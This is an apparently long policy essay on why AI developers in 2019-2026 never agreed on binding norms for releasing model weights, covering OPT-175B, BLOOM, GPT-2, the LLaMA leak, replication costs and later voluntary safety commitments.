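Meta AI's *Applications of Meta's OPT-175B* (2022) reports that Meta received more than 4,500 requests for the model in under three months and approved 668 organisations and other applicants in 49 countries, including about 300 universities. These figures can't be used to calculate an approval rate, since several people at one university may have applied separately and Meta may still have been processing requests. They do show that Meta could give hundreds of institutions access without giving it to everyone, although any of those institutions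 could have leaked the weights.

BigScience considered a non-commercial licence too, but decided against it. Jernite, Talat and colleagues (2022) explained in *Social Context of LLMs* that commercial use was hard to define, and that whether a use was commercial often had less to do with its risk of harm than its other features did. A non-commercial licence could allow a free tool used to harass people while prohibiting a paid one that helps doctors. BigScience therefore restricted particular uses instead. In the licence's preamble, BigScience (2022) said it wanted to balance open and responsible development.

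Meta cited an existing norm as a reason to be more open. Zhang and colleagues said they were following the Partnership on AI's recommendations when they disclosed how they had trained OPT-175B and how much computing power it took. This is one of the clearest cases of a developer acting on any of the four proposals. The Partnership had asked researchers to report computing power but not to release weights, so Meta went well beyond the recommendation in the direction it already favoured.

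People from the open projects also helped with the Stanford proposal. Liang and colleagues thanked Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face and Susan Zhang of Meta for comments on their draft, and Zhang's team thanked Liang and Bommasani for discussing responsible release. Both groups wanted more researchers to have access to models, which the review board was meant to provide. They disagreed about who should have a say in decisions about access. Liang and colleagues argued that democracy meant fair procedures for making collective decisions, and that letting anyone have the technology was not enough.

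### Could they have agreed on a rule?

None of the four proposals contained a rule against publishing the weights of models like GPT-3, so developers who favored open release cannot have defeated one. They may have discouraged anyone from writing one. Liang and colleagues, for instance, had consulted people who would have objected. Such a rule had no chance of general agreement, since EleutherAI existed to publish models like GPT-3 and BigScience had obtained a public computing grant for a project built around openness.

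The groups discussed here could probably all have accepted a narrower rule that nobody should publish the weights of a model far beyond any existing one until outsiders had tested it. EleutherAI wrote that it would not release a "truly unprecedentedly large model", because nobody could know what it might do. Its example had a quadrillion parameters, about 5,700 times as many as GPT-3. Liang and colleagues were also worried mainly about future models. OPT-175B and BLOOM were both about the size of GPT-3, which was by then two years old.

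2022 would have been a good time to agree on such a rule, because it would have required no sacrifice from open developers at that point. They would still have had to settle what counted as far beyond existing models, which tests to run and who would judge the results. EleutherAI's example suggests that it would have set the threshold very high, though nobody seems to have asked.

The commitment to open science therefore explains why the field did not converge on withholding weights, but not why developers who were willing to write licences, vet applicants and publish logbooks were never required to, or why companies that kept their weights private had no binding duties either.

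### Evidence since 2024

The marginal risk of open weights is the harm people do with them beyond what they could have done with closed models and other tools. Counting every crime committed with open models would overstate this risk, because some of the criminals would have managed without them, while judging it only by what the most capable attackers could do anyway would understate it. EleutherAI's remark about cheap troll farms was an early argument that the marginal risk was low.

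The case for research access has held up fairly well. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues complained that companies' terms of service were obstructing independent safety research, as one would expect when researchers need permission from the company they are studying. But they proposed legal protection for researchers, which would help even if no one published weights. Biderman, of EleutherAI, told the US Senate that withholding models like GPT-3 had stifled research on their capabilities, limitations and biases. EleutherAI had an obvious interest in saying so, but it had also spent years doing the kind of research it wanted others to be able to do. Part of its stated mission is still to ensure that people outside a handful of companies can study foundation models.

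EleutherAI's argument that release was safe has held up less well. It reasoned that because GPT-3 had done no great harm, publishing a model of the same size was safe. That reasoning does not cover the far more capable models that developers have built since, and EleutherAI never claimed that it did. Whittlestone and Ovadya had written in 2019 that if such systems were coming soon, which they were, it would be worth developing publication norms before anyone needed them.

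*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) reports on a group of participants who set out priorities for open AI, including studies comparing open and closed release in different fields. The participants disagreed about whether openness was an end in itself or a means to something else, and whether it should be mandatory or conditional.

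## Distrust of the companies proposing the norms

Some developers might have accepted limits on release if someone other than OpenAI had proposed them. OpenAI did more than any other company to promote caution about releasing models, and it also sold access to the models it withheld. Outsiders could suspect it of proposing rules that suited its business and doubt that any process it helped run would be fair. People could share this distrust without believing in open science, since someone who wanted OpenAI to keep GPT-3's weights private might still not have wanted it to write the rules.

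### What the API sellers stood to gain

When OpenAI launched its API in June 2020, it gave three reasons for not publishing the models (OpenAI, 2020). It said that sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work, that most outsiders could not afford to run such large models, and that it could respond to misuse more easily through an API. Three months later, OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products.

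OpenAI was therefore candid about the money, but outsiders could not tell how much the safety reason had counted. The Partnership on AI saw this as a general problem. In its 2021 white paper, it accepted that companies might have good reasons to withhold parts of their research, but said it was difficult to distinguish this from protecting valuable intellectual property. It also worried that companies might talk about minor risks to distract from the risks in their core business.

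The joint best practices of June 2022 closely resembled what OpenAI was already doing. In 2020 it was reviewing customers' applications before they went live, and cutting off users for spam or astroturfing, which means faking grassroots support. Two years later OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs recommended similar measures to every provider. Their hope that the principles would be useful "regardless of release strategy" holds for some of the recommendations better than others:

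| Recommendation | Can a developer follow it after publishing the weights? |
|---|---|
| Publish rules against misuse | Yes, in a licence, but enforcement is hard |
| Limit the rate of use | No |
| Filter content | Only until users remove the filter |
| Approve applications before they go live | No, though it can vet who gets the weights |
| Monitor for unusual activity | No, because the model runs on other people's computers |
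| Evaluate the model | Yes, and it can do so before release |
| Reduce bias and unsafe behaviour | Yes, but users can undo some of this with further training |
| Document weaknesses | Yes |
| Build diverse teams and consult widely | Yes |
| Share lessons about misuse | Partly, since it sees less of the misuse |
| Treat workers well | Yes |

The companies' advice about building and documenting a model applies well to openly released models, and open developers were already following some of it. Meta, for example, had published OPT-175B's toxicity results a month earlier. Most of the advice about controlling users does not apply. The companies said only that enforcement "may include" rate limits and monitoring, so a developer could choose other measures, but few are available once it has posted the weights.

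OpenAI's licence for GPT-2 asked people to use the model responsibly and to label the text they generated with it. Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford thesis based on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, found no sign that OpenAI had tried to enforce those terms. One interviewee said OpenAI had considered using licences to prevent misuse, but saw that they would be useless against actors such as an authoritarian government.

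If a government had made the 2022 principles compulsory as written, API sellers could have complied almost at once, while developers of open-weight models would have struggled. This gave the companies proposing them a conflict of interest, but it doesn't make the principles wrong. Advice to stop spammers, for example, is good even if the company giving it benefits. The companies' interests show more clearly in what they left out, since they recommended nothing that would have burdened an API seller much, such as an outside audit or a waiting period before launch.

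Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and John Bansemer of CSET praised the statement. VentureBeat thought this might indicate an emerging consensus, because Anthropic and Google were also developing language models commercially. But their commercial interests also made their support less independent. Anthropic and Google were rivals of the three companies, yet they had similar reasons to like rules designed for models that stay on the developer's servers. Microsoft had a license to use GPT-3. Bansemer had no language model to sell, but he only called the principles an important contribution to the debate. The supporters quoted by OpenAI did not include Meta, EleutherAI or Hugging Face, which would have found the principles hardest to follow.

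Liang's supporting quotation was the most guarded. He raised the legitimacy of the process and wanted more people from universities, industry and civil society to help write detailed norms. Three companies had written these principles before inviting others to join them, so even a critic who agreed with every principle could object to how they were written.

### The charge that GPT-2 was a publicity stunt

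Before OpenAI had an API to sell, critics had already accused it of acting out of self-interest. When it withheld GPT-2 in February 2019, François Chollet, creator of the Keras deep learning library, was among those who called the decision a fear-mongering publicity stunt, according to VentureBeat. Another prominent researcher, Anima Anandkumar, accused OpenAI of using the supposed danger as clickbait. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied that the company was worried about people using the model to impersonate others or fabricate news.

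OpenAI made the suspicion worse by letting a few journalists try the model before it published the research. EFF, an American digital-rights group, complained that this early access had produced alarming headlines but left outside experts unable to judge how dangerous the model was.

In a blog post carried by Zeus News, the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton accepted that OpenAI's staff might be sincerely worried, but said the company had a history of promoting immature work to the press. He considered GPT-2 good but ordinary research, the kind dozens of other labs might produce within a month or two.

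Shevlane explains why even a sincere lab would have been distrusted. To justify withholding a model, a lab has to say that the model can do something dangerous that existing models cannot, which amounts to claiming a scientific breakthrough. Many university researchers already thought that company labs were better at marketing their papers and got too much credit for them, so they took OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 as a boast. One mocked the company by pointing out how small GPT-2's improvement was on a standard test of predicting words in Wikipedia articles.

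Some evidence suggests that OpenAI wanted to shape the public debate. In January 2019, a Google blog post listed writing realistic long articles as an exciting possible use of a model similar to OpenAI's. An interviewee recalled that OpenAI reacted by expecting others to start talking about the technology soon, and remembered thinking, "We should try and frame this." But a company that sincerely wants to warn people also needs their attention, so this doesn't settle whether OpenAI was sincere.

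The suspicion that OpenAI was protecting a product fits GPT-2 less well than GPT-3, because OpenAI gave away the full GPT-2 model in November 2019 but never gave away GPT-3. In March 2019, a month after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI had also changed from a non-profit to a hybrid that could pay investors a capped profit. Liang and colleagues later gave a good reason not to rely on any one company's judgement, however well it behaved at the time: its "abilities and commitments may change in the future". Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, had accused OpenAI of rewriting its safety history.

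Yet people who disagreed with OpenAI sometimes followed its example. Grover was a model built in 2019 to generate and detect fake news. Its lead author told Shevlane that "the biggest danger is not releasing it", because researchers needed to study such models. His team still withheld the largest version from the public, partly to avoid offending colleagues who were more worried, and gave it to researchers who asked by email.

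### Google's dismissal of Timnit Gebru

In December 2020 Google fired Timnit Gebru, the co-leader of its AI ethics team, after a dispute over a research paper about large language models. Gebru had been criticising these models, which Google was building into its products. The firing caused a massive backlash, according to Tech Brew's *At Stanford's "foundation models" workshop, large language model debate resurfaces* (2021).

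Five months later, the Partnership on AI wrote that "recent events" had raised concerns about companies influencing their researchers' papers and about the researchers' academic freedom. It did not name Gebru but was probably referring at least partly to her case. It suggested that authors disclose their funding more explicitly and report any changes their employer had made to a paper, though it wasn't sure how anyone would enforce the second suggestion.

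The dismissal was awkward for the Partnership's proposal, which asked research leaders, including those in companies, to review the possible harms of a project early. Managers could use such a review to block papers that were embarrassing as well as papers that were dangerous. The Partnership acknowledged that companies rarely publish the details of their internal reviews, so outsiders usually cannot tell why a paper was blocked. It recommended that companies discuss their procedures publicly and commend researchers who identify harms. Google had just given researchers a reason to doubt that a company would commend them for identifying harms from its own products.

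### Criticism of Stanford's new centre

Stanford's CRFM attracted some of the same distrust, although it was not a company. When it launched in August 2021, Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute called the term "foundation model" an "attempt at erasure". Whittaker argued that people who searched for the new name would not find the earlier criticism of large language models or the history of Gebru's dismissal. Liang replied that a foundation is unfinished and can be shaky, so the word was not meant as praise.

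In *Reflections on Foundation Models*, Bommasani and Liang conceded that the new name might cause people to overlook earlier criticism. They said they had considered alternatives such as "base model" and "platform model", and had held a tournament among the centre's members to choose one. They thought "large language model" was too narrow, because some of these models worked with images or other data. They also argued that calling a model a foundation made its faults seem more serious, since other systems would inherit them. Their review board proposal the following year did cite some of the earlier criticism, in a paper by Emily Bender, Gebru and others on the dangers of language models.

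Some of the criticism had little to do with anybody's interests. Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley, called the models "castles in the air" at the centre's first workshop, as quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Has AI found a new Foundation?* (2021). In *Response on "Foundation Models"*, Malik (2021) liked the idea of training large general models and adapting them to particular tasks, which he had helped to pioneer in computer vision, but objected to treating the models as the foundation of AI.

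Other critics thought the centre had taken too much for granted. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, asked whether "don't" was a possible answer to its questions about how to develop these models, and whether industry would listen if universities and governments gave that answer. Whittaker warned that giving more people access to the necessary computing resources could increase the power of the few companies that controlled those resources. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI compared industry control of AI research to the days when doctors endorsed cigarettes.

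These objections apply quite well to the review board that CRFM proposed nine months later. The board could have recommended against giving a particular researcher access to a model, but not against building the model. Researchers would also have needed companies' permission to study the models. Biderman still commented on a draft of the proposal, which suggests that distrust of industry did not rule out working on norms with people who wanted its cooperation.

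### Who should sit on the board?

Liang and colleagues wanted a "pragmatic balance" between a board dominated by developers, which the public would distrust, and one without them, which might achieve little. They did not say how many seats developers should get.

Under the proposed review process, the developer whose model a researcher wanted to study would have invited the research proposals, served as one of at least three reviewers, and made the final decision. Changing how many seats each group held would therefore not have solved the problem. If a researcher had asked Google for access to PaLM to look for racial bias, Google would have had an obvious interest in rejecting a study likely to embarrass it. The other reviewers could not have overruled Google and could only have hoped that publicity would stop it.

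Google could have recused itself in such a case, but for antitrust reasons the board would also have had to keep Google's confidential plans from its competitors. Together, these precautions might have excluded nearly every industry member from the cases they knew most about. It might have been better to have developers answer the board's technical questions without voting. The board would still have had the benefit of their practical knowledge, but developers would have had less reason to join and to accept its advice.

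A survey suggests that researchers could have trusted a body that included both companies and other organisations. In autumn 2019, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* asked machine-learning researchers how much they trusted organisations to shape AI in the public interest, on a scale from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal). The average was 2.12 for non-governmental scientific organisations and 1.89 for the Partnership on AI, which had companies among its members. OpenAI scored 1.50, the highest of any company, despite the row over GPT-2 earlier that year. Google scored 1.35 and Facebook 0.58.

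Only 17 per cent of the researchers contacted took part. They did so before Google fired Gebru, so trust may have been lower by the time CRFM proposed its board. In a comparable survey from 2018, the American public rated the groups almost equally, giving technology companies 1.33 and the Partnership and scientific organisations 1.35 each.

The same researchers were fairly open to restrictions, and about 59 per cent agreed that research institutions, including companies, should discuss the ethical implications of work before publishing it. Distrust of companies was therefore real but uneven, and it is hard to find a case from 2020–2022 in which it stopped a norm from becoming binding. No proposal got far enough for anyone to refuse to be bound by it on those grounds. Distrust probably did more to limit how norms could be designed, because companies had the models and the expertise but few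 outsiders would have wanted them to judge their own compliance.

### Sacks and Amodei in 2026

Critics later made the same charge against proposals for regulation. In August 2026 David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, accused Dario Amodei of Anthropic of "regulatory capture". Sacks meant that Anthropic was using fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only it could easily follow, which would eliminate competition from start-ups and open-source models. He added that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that license drivers, and that models would wait in long queues for approval. The next month, the chair of the FTC voiced a similar suspicion about the labs' request for an antitrust waiver.

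Amodei replied that Anthropic tried hard to propose rules that would slow the leading companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it had supported exempted companies with revenue or training costs below a certain level, or applied only to the most advanced models. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, also disputed that safety rules destroy competition, pointing out that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000. Kahn conceded that large chains probably find the rules easier to follow, but thought the rules left the public better off.

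Exemptions are a better answer to distrust than a declaration of good intentions, because anyone can read a bill and see who has to comply. The 2022 joint statement, though only voluntary, contained no exemptions. But an exemption based on size does not help a developer that spends heavily on a model and then publishes the weights. Amodei said he wanted rules that allowed open-weight models while addressing their particular risks. The three companies had hoped for something similar in 2022, and their advice on controlling users shows how difficult this is to achieve.

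Amodei blamed the public's negative view of AI on "a crisis of trust", and said companies would have to earn that trust back by delivering real benefits, such as curing cancer. Such benefits might well make people like AI companies more, but would not help them judge whether a rule Anthropic proposed favoured Anthropic.

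## How quickly withheld models were replicated

Even a developer who fully trusted OpenAI could have thought release norms were pointless. If someone else will soon publish an equivalent model, withholding one protects nobody, and the developer gives up the benefits of releasing it. EleutherAI made roughly this argument about GPT-3. Whether the argument was right depends on how soon equivalent models appeared, how good they were, and who had access to them.

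### The timeline

In the table below, the lag is the number of full months between the announcement of a model that OpenAI withheld or restricted and the date someone else released a counterpart.

| Restricted model | Counterpart | Released | Parameters | Who could get the weights | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (February 2019, 1.5 billion) | OpenGPT-2 | August 2019 | 1.5 billion | Anyone | 6 |
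| GPT-3 (May 2020, 175 billion) | EleutherAI's GPT-Neo | March 2021 | 2.7 billion | Anyone | 9 |
| | EleutherAI's GPT-J | June 2021 | 6 billion | Anyone | 12 |
| | EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 20 billion | Anyone | 20 |
| | Meta's OPT-175B | May 2022 | 175 billion | Approved researchers | 23 |
| | Yandex's YaLM-100B | June 2022 | 100 billion | Anyone | 24 |
| | BigScience's BLOOM | July 2022 | 176 billion | Anyone who accepted the licence | 25 |
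| | Tsinghua University's GLM-130B | August 2022 | 130 billion | Approved applicants | 26 |
| DALL-E 2 (April 2022, 3.5 billion) | Stability AI's Stable Diffusion | August 2022 | About 1 billion | Anyone who accepted the licence | 4 |

GPT-2 fits EleutherAI's argument well. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had just finished master's degrees at Brown University, trained OpenGPT-2 with about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing from Google. They finished before OpenAI had completed its staged release.

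The lag between the image generators DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion is even shorter, but Stable Diffusion used a method that researchers in Munich and at the start-up Runway had published in December 2021, before OpenAI announced DALL-E 2. Keeping DALL-E 2 completely secret would probably not have delayed Stable Diffusion much.

GPT-3 took far longer to replicate. EleutherAI's first two alternatives to it had less than a twentieth of its parameters. Meta matched its size after 23 months but vetted everyone who asked for the weights, so BLOOM was the first model of that size that anyone could download.

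The terms for GLM-130B are less clear. Its developers' paper, *GLM-130B* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2022), calls the weights publicly accessible, but Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* reports that people still needed approval to download them in November 2022.

Ben Cottier wrote that study for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, after about 500 hours of work and exchanges with some 30 experts. Many of its figures are estimates, given with wide ranges.

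### What it took to build another GPT-3

Cottier counted a model as a replication only if its developer had trained it from scratch with the same architecture and it scored within 2 per cent of the original on the same tests. By this standard, OPT-175B was the only replication of GPT-3 that Cottier found, and it barely qualified because it was about 2 per cent less accurate on average across 14 tests. EleutherAI also tried to replicate GPT-3 but got no further than a model with 20 billion parameters.

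Cottier's estimates of what the two models required, with 90 per cent confidence ranges in brackets, are as follows:

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All computing, including trial runs | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

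Meta's final run cost about a seventh as much as OpenAI's, largely because Meta used newer chips, Nvidia's A100s, which can be up to six times as efficient as the V100s OpenAI used.

To replicate a withheld model, a developer needed a method, data, computing power and skilled people. OpenAI had supplied the method for GPT-3 in its paper. In their review board proposal, Liang and colleagues warned that a detailed enough paper could be as useful as the model itself to a well-resourced organisation. EleutherAI copied GPT-3's training settings from the paper instead of searching for its own, which Cottier thinks saved it about a month.

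Data was not a serious obstacle either. Cottier estimates that OpenAI's raw training text cost about $660,000 to produce, which is small compared with the cost of computing. The lack of a large enough public dataset delayed GPT-NeoX-20B by perhaps four weeks. EleutherAI then published the dataset it had built, the Pile, and both Meta and the Tsinghua team trained on it. Each group that published its data or software made the next group's work easier.

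Computing power was the main obstacle to replication. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of one. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so it needed about 3.15 × 10²³ operations. Zhang and colleagues used 992 A100 chips to train OPT-175B.

Groups without that kind of money needed a sponsor. CoreWeave, a cloud company, provided EleutherAI's computing power, about a third of what OpenAI had used for GPT-3. BLOOM was trained on a French public supercomputer. Its model card, reproduced in *Stronger Together* (2023), lists the French government, Hugging Face and the contributors' own organisations as funders.

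The last requirement was people who had done similar work. Meta's engineers had to restart training by hand, and hardware failures caused an estimated 70 or more automatic restarts. Zeng and colleagues had more than 30 failed trials before finding a stable way to train GLM-130B.

Experience and money could partly replace each other. Cottier estimates that a team of about four with $10 million for computing would have been enough if they had two years' combined experience training large language models. A developer with $2 million would have needed the staff and hardware of one of the top three to seven labs.

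Few groups met these requirements. Cottier was 85 per cent confident that every publicly known model like GPT-3 developed in the two years after GPT-3's publication came from a machine-learning company with more than $10 million, or from such a company working with a university or state body. According to *BLOOM*, EleutherAI was the only non-corporate group outside China developing large language models before BigScience began.

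The computation needed to match GPT-3 was falling, however. In March 2022, DeepMind published evidence that developers had been making their models too big and training them on too little text. By DeepMind's formula, a model with 15 billion parameters trained on 1.17 trillion tokens should predict text as well as GPT-3. Training it would take about 1.05 × 10²³ operations (6 × 15 billion × 1.17 trillion), a third of what OpenAI had used. It would also be much cheaper to run.

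### How good the counterparts were

A model with as many parameters as GPT-3 was not necessarily as good. Zhang and colleagues found that, without worked examples in the prompt, OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 of 16 tasks and did worse on three. With one or more examples, it fell somewhat further behind on average.

BLOOM did less well in English. Zeng and colleagues reported that on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, their model GLM-130B beat GPT-3 by 5.0 per cent, OPT-175B by 6.5 per cent and BLOOM by 13.0 per cent, which puts OPT close to GPT-3 and BLOOM well behind. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, GLM-130B led GPT-3 by only 0.9 per cent but BLOOM by 12.7 per cent. Developers tend to report tests on which their own model does well, but Zeng's team had no obvious reason to favour GPT-3 over BLOOM.

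*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), an independent comparison of 30 models from 12 organisations under the same conditions, also ranked BLOOM below OPT. OPT-175B was the most accurate open model overall, while BLOOM came near the bottom of the top ten. YaLM-100B won fewer than a quarter of its head-to-head comparisons with other models, perhaps because Yandex, a Russian company, had trained it largely on Russian. The main tests were all in English, so they did not measure much of what BLOOM and YaLM-100B were designed to do.

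The 2 per cent difference between OPT-175B and GPT-3 means little, because the format of a test can change a model's score by much more. On one test of common sense, OPT-175B scored 79.1 per cent when the researchers presented each possible answer separately and 30.2 per cent when they listed the answers together, as in a multiple-choice exam.

By the time outsiders could get these models, OpenAI was selling text-davinci-002, an improved model trained to follow instructions. It won more than 90 per cent of its comparisons with other models, and scored 65.1 per cent on reasoning problems in ordinary language, against 29.4 per cent for OPT-175B. A researcher who obtained OPT-175B in 2022 therefore had something close to the GPT-3 of 2020, but not the best model that OpenAI's customers were using.

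### The LLaMA leak

Meta tried gated release again with LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion parameters announced on 24 February 2023. Researchers could apply for the weights, as they had for OPT-175B. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the weights on 4chan, which let anyone download them. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it could not recover the ones people already had.

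LLaMA was also much easier to use than OPT-175B. Meta reported that the version with 13 billion parameters beat GPT-3 on most tests. It had trained that version on a trillion tokens, close to what DeepMind's formula implies. Hobbyists were soon running the smallest version on laptops, whereas a leaked copy of OPT-175B would have required a server with several expensive chips.

Solaiman thought that gating had some value even though approved users could pass the weights on, because it still created a barrier. That view is reasonable for a model that few people can run, but harder to defend for LLaMA, since one leak removed the barrier for everybody. Liang and colleagues' suggestion that researchers could work with the weights on the developer's own computers would have been safer.

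### One developer is enough

It takes only one careless or defiant recipient to leak a model, or one willing developer to release one openly. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analysed the general problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). Suppose several well-meaning people can each do something that affects everyone, and each judges separately whether it would do more good than harm. Even if most of them correctly judge that it would be harmful, it will still happen if one of them is too optimistic. This becomes more likely as the number of people who can act increases.

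If each of *n* developers independently releases a model with probability *p*, the chance that all of them hold back is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance that at least one releases is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.1, the chance of at least one release is 10 per cent for one developer, 41 per cent for five, 65 per cent for ten and 88 per cent for twenty.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position not rely on their own judgement alone and, for example, act only if most of the group agrees. A release norm could have provided a similar check on developers' individual judgement. But the argument assumes that release would be harmful, and EleutherAI denied this about models like GPT-3.

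Real developers do not decide independently, because they read the same research and can make the same mistakes. If all ten developers always reached the same decision, the chance of a release would stay at 10 per cent.

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, then a student and later a co-founder of EleutherAI, announced that he had replicated GPT-2 and would publish the result. He changed his mind after discussions with OpenAI's staff and others, partly because he did not want to undermine an attempt to build norms. But his decision did not bind anyone else, and another replication, OpenGPT-2, came out two months later.

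Some people worked on several of the projects. BLOOM's contributors included Gokaslan, Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, and Rishi Bommasani, who helped write the Stanford board proposal. BLOOM's release also meant that a developer could prevent less harm by withholding a similar model.

Developers also differ in how willing they are to release. Suppose nine of the ten each have a 1 per cent chance of releasing and the tenth has a 90 per cent chance. The chance of at least one release is 1 − 0.1 × 0.99⁹, or about 91 per cent. Even if the nine cautious developers promised never to release, that chance would fall only to 90 per cent. A norm that EleutherAI rejected would have had this weakness if EleutherAI could have afforded to train a model as large as GPT-3.

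Even an imperfect norm can delay the first release of a model. Suppose that ten developers each have a 10 per cent chance of releasing in any given year. The chance that at least one releases is 65 per cent a year, so the first release comes after about 1.5 years on average (1 ÷ 0.65). If a norm halves each developer's chance, the group's chance falls to 40 per cent a year and the average wait rises to 2.5 years. Somebody still releases eventually, but about a year later on average.

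### Did replication make the norms pointless?

EleutherAI was right about rich organisations. DeepMind finished training Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper. Cottier thinks Google and DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers, and mainly lacked the knowledge that such a large model would be so useful. OpenAI could not keep that knowledge from them by withholding GPT-3's weights.

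Cottier identified nine models similar to GPT-3 that developers had built before OPT-175B, and none of those developers made the weights widely available. No binding norm required them to withhold the weights, and they probably often did so for commercial reasons. For nearly two years, the public could not download an equivalent of GPT-3, even though several companies had one.

That period matters because using a model is much cheaper than building it. Cottier estimates that someone with the right skills could run BLOOM for a day and generate 150 million English words for $240. Producing as much text as 1 per cent of a year's tweets would cost about $160,000 in computing and $250,000 in labour. A propaganda outfit could afford that more easily than the millions of dollars needed to train the model, so publishing the weights substantially affected who could use it.

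Developers could also slow replication by delaying their papers. Cottier estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for about four months and DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for about nine, both partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. He guesses that if OpenAI had never published its papers on GPT-3 and on how models improve with size, another developer would have made the same discoveries about six months later, with a range of one to 18 months.

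Cottier thinks publicity about what GPT-3 could do most encouraged others to build similar models, followed by sponsored computing power and then open-source training software. Advertising a model's abilities therefore sped up the replication that withholding its weights slowed. None of the four release proposals limited publicity.

Restricting access to a model also gave others a reason to replicate it. Zhang and colleagues said they built OPT-175B because researchers could not properly study existing models. If OpenAI had let many outside researchers work with GPT-3's weights under supervision, Meta would have had a weaker case for building its own model. The Stanford board might have reduced this incentive, but the proposal for it came two weeks after Meta announced OPT-175B.

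Fast replication also cannot explain why the earliest proposals were so weak. When NeurIPS introduced its impact statement in 2020, nobody had released a counterpart to GPT-3. When the Partnership on AI published its white paper in May 2021, the largest model EleutherAI had released had 2.7 billion parameters. People may have expected quick replication because of GPT-2, but GPT-3 cost far more to train.

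A norm could therefore have delayed wide access to a model, perhaps by a year or more for one as expensive as GPT-3. OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse during its staged release of GPT-2. A delay would have been more valuable for a model with dangerous abilities, if somebody used the time to test it and acted on the results.

### The gap in 2026

Open-weight models have since come much closer to the best closed ones. SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, combined four tests into one score, with the best model of each period set to 100 on each test. Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, scored 39.9 against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which scored 94.1 against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

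Recent estimates of the remaining gap range from about three to ten months. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January 2026. An earlier estimate from the group, using the same index, was three months.

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong covering 17 tests, found that open models lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably a better measure of how models handle new problems.

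These figures are not directly comparable with the 23 months between GPT-3 and OPT-175B, because Meta was trying to copy one particular model, while today's open-weight developers build their own and the researchers compare general ability. The comparison also omits unreleased closed models, so the gap to the best model in existence is larger. Still, a developer that withholds its weights today can expect the public to be able to download an equally capable model much sooner than was the case with GPT-3.

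A delay of a few months before a withheld model is replicated can be useful if people know how to use the time. For example, if a company finds that its new closed model can break into widely used software, the maintainers could repair that software before anyone can download a model with similar skills.

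## Voluntary commitments made to governments since 2023

The leading developers could make good use of even a few months' delay only if they agreed on what to test before releasing a model. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had praised the joint best practices of 2022 without promising to follow them. But in July 2023, all three, along with Amazon, Inflection, Meta and OpenAI, made a common set of voluntary safety commitments to the White House.

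Companies made more promises to governments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and again on 29 September 2026 at the White House, in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signatories | 7 companies | 16 companies | 6 companies |
| Main duty bearing on release | Test models inside and outside the company | Do not deploy a model above the company's own risk threshold | Monitor models during training and deployment |
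| Deadline | None, though companies were to start at once | Risk thresholds by the next summit, in France | None at signing; dates added in December |
| Outside check on the promise | None | None with power over the company | An auditor whom the company hires |
| Penalty for breach | None | None | None |

### The White House commitments of 2023

Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined the White House commitments in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. Three of the eight commitments bear most directly on release. Companies promised to have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to report publicly what their models could and could not do, and to protect unreleased weights from theft. The last promise covered only weights that a company wanted to keep private, so Meta could sign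 it and keep publishing its models' weights.

The July version of the White House commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than GPT-4 and any other model already released. A company a little behind the leaders could therefore have released a new model without testing it and still kept its commitments. In September the White House changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the signatory's own best model.

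The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. President Biden then issued an executive order on AI with some mandatory requirements, but President Trump later rescinded the order. Nobody withdrew the voluntary commitments, so they formally outlasted it.

### Scoring the companies

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough check on these promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company had outsiders red-team its models, and scored all 16 signatories on each. A company got a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the item described.

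The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came top with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Amazon and Meta each scored 67 per cent, and Apple came last with 13. Cohere, which had helped write the 2022 best practices, scored 43.

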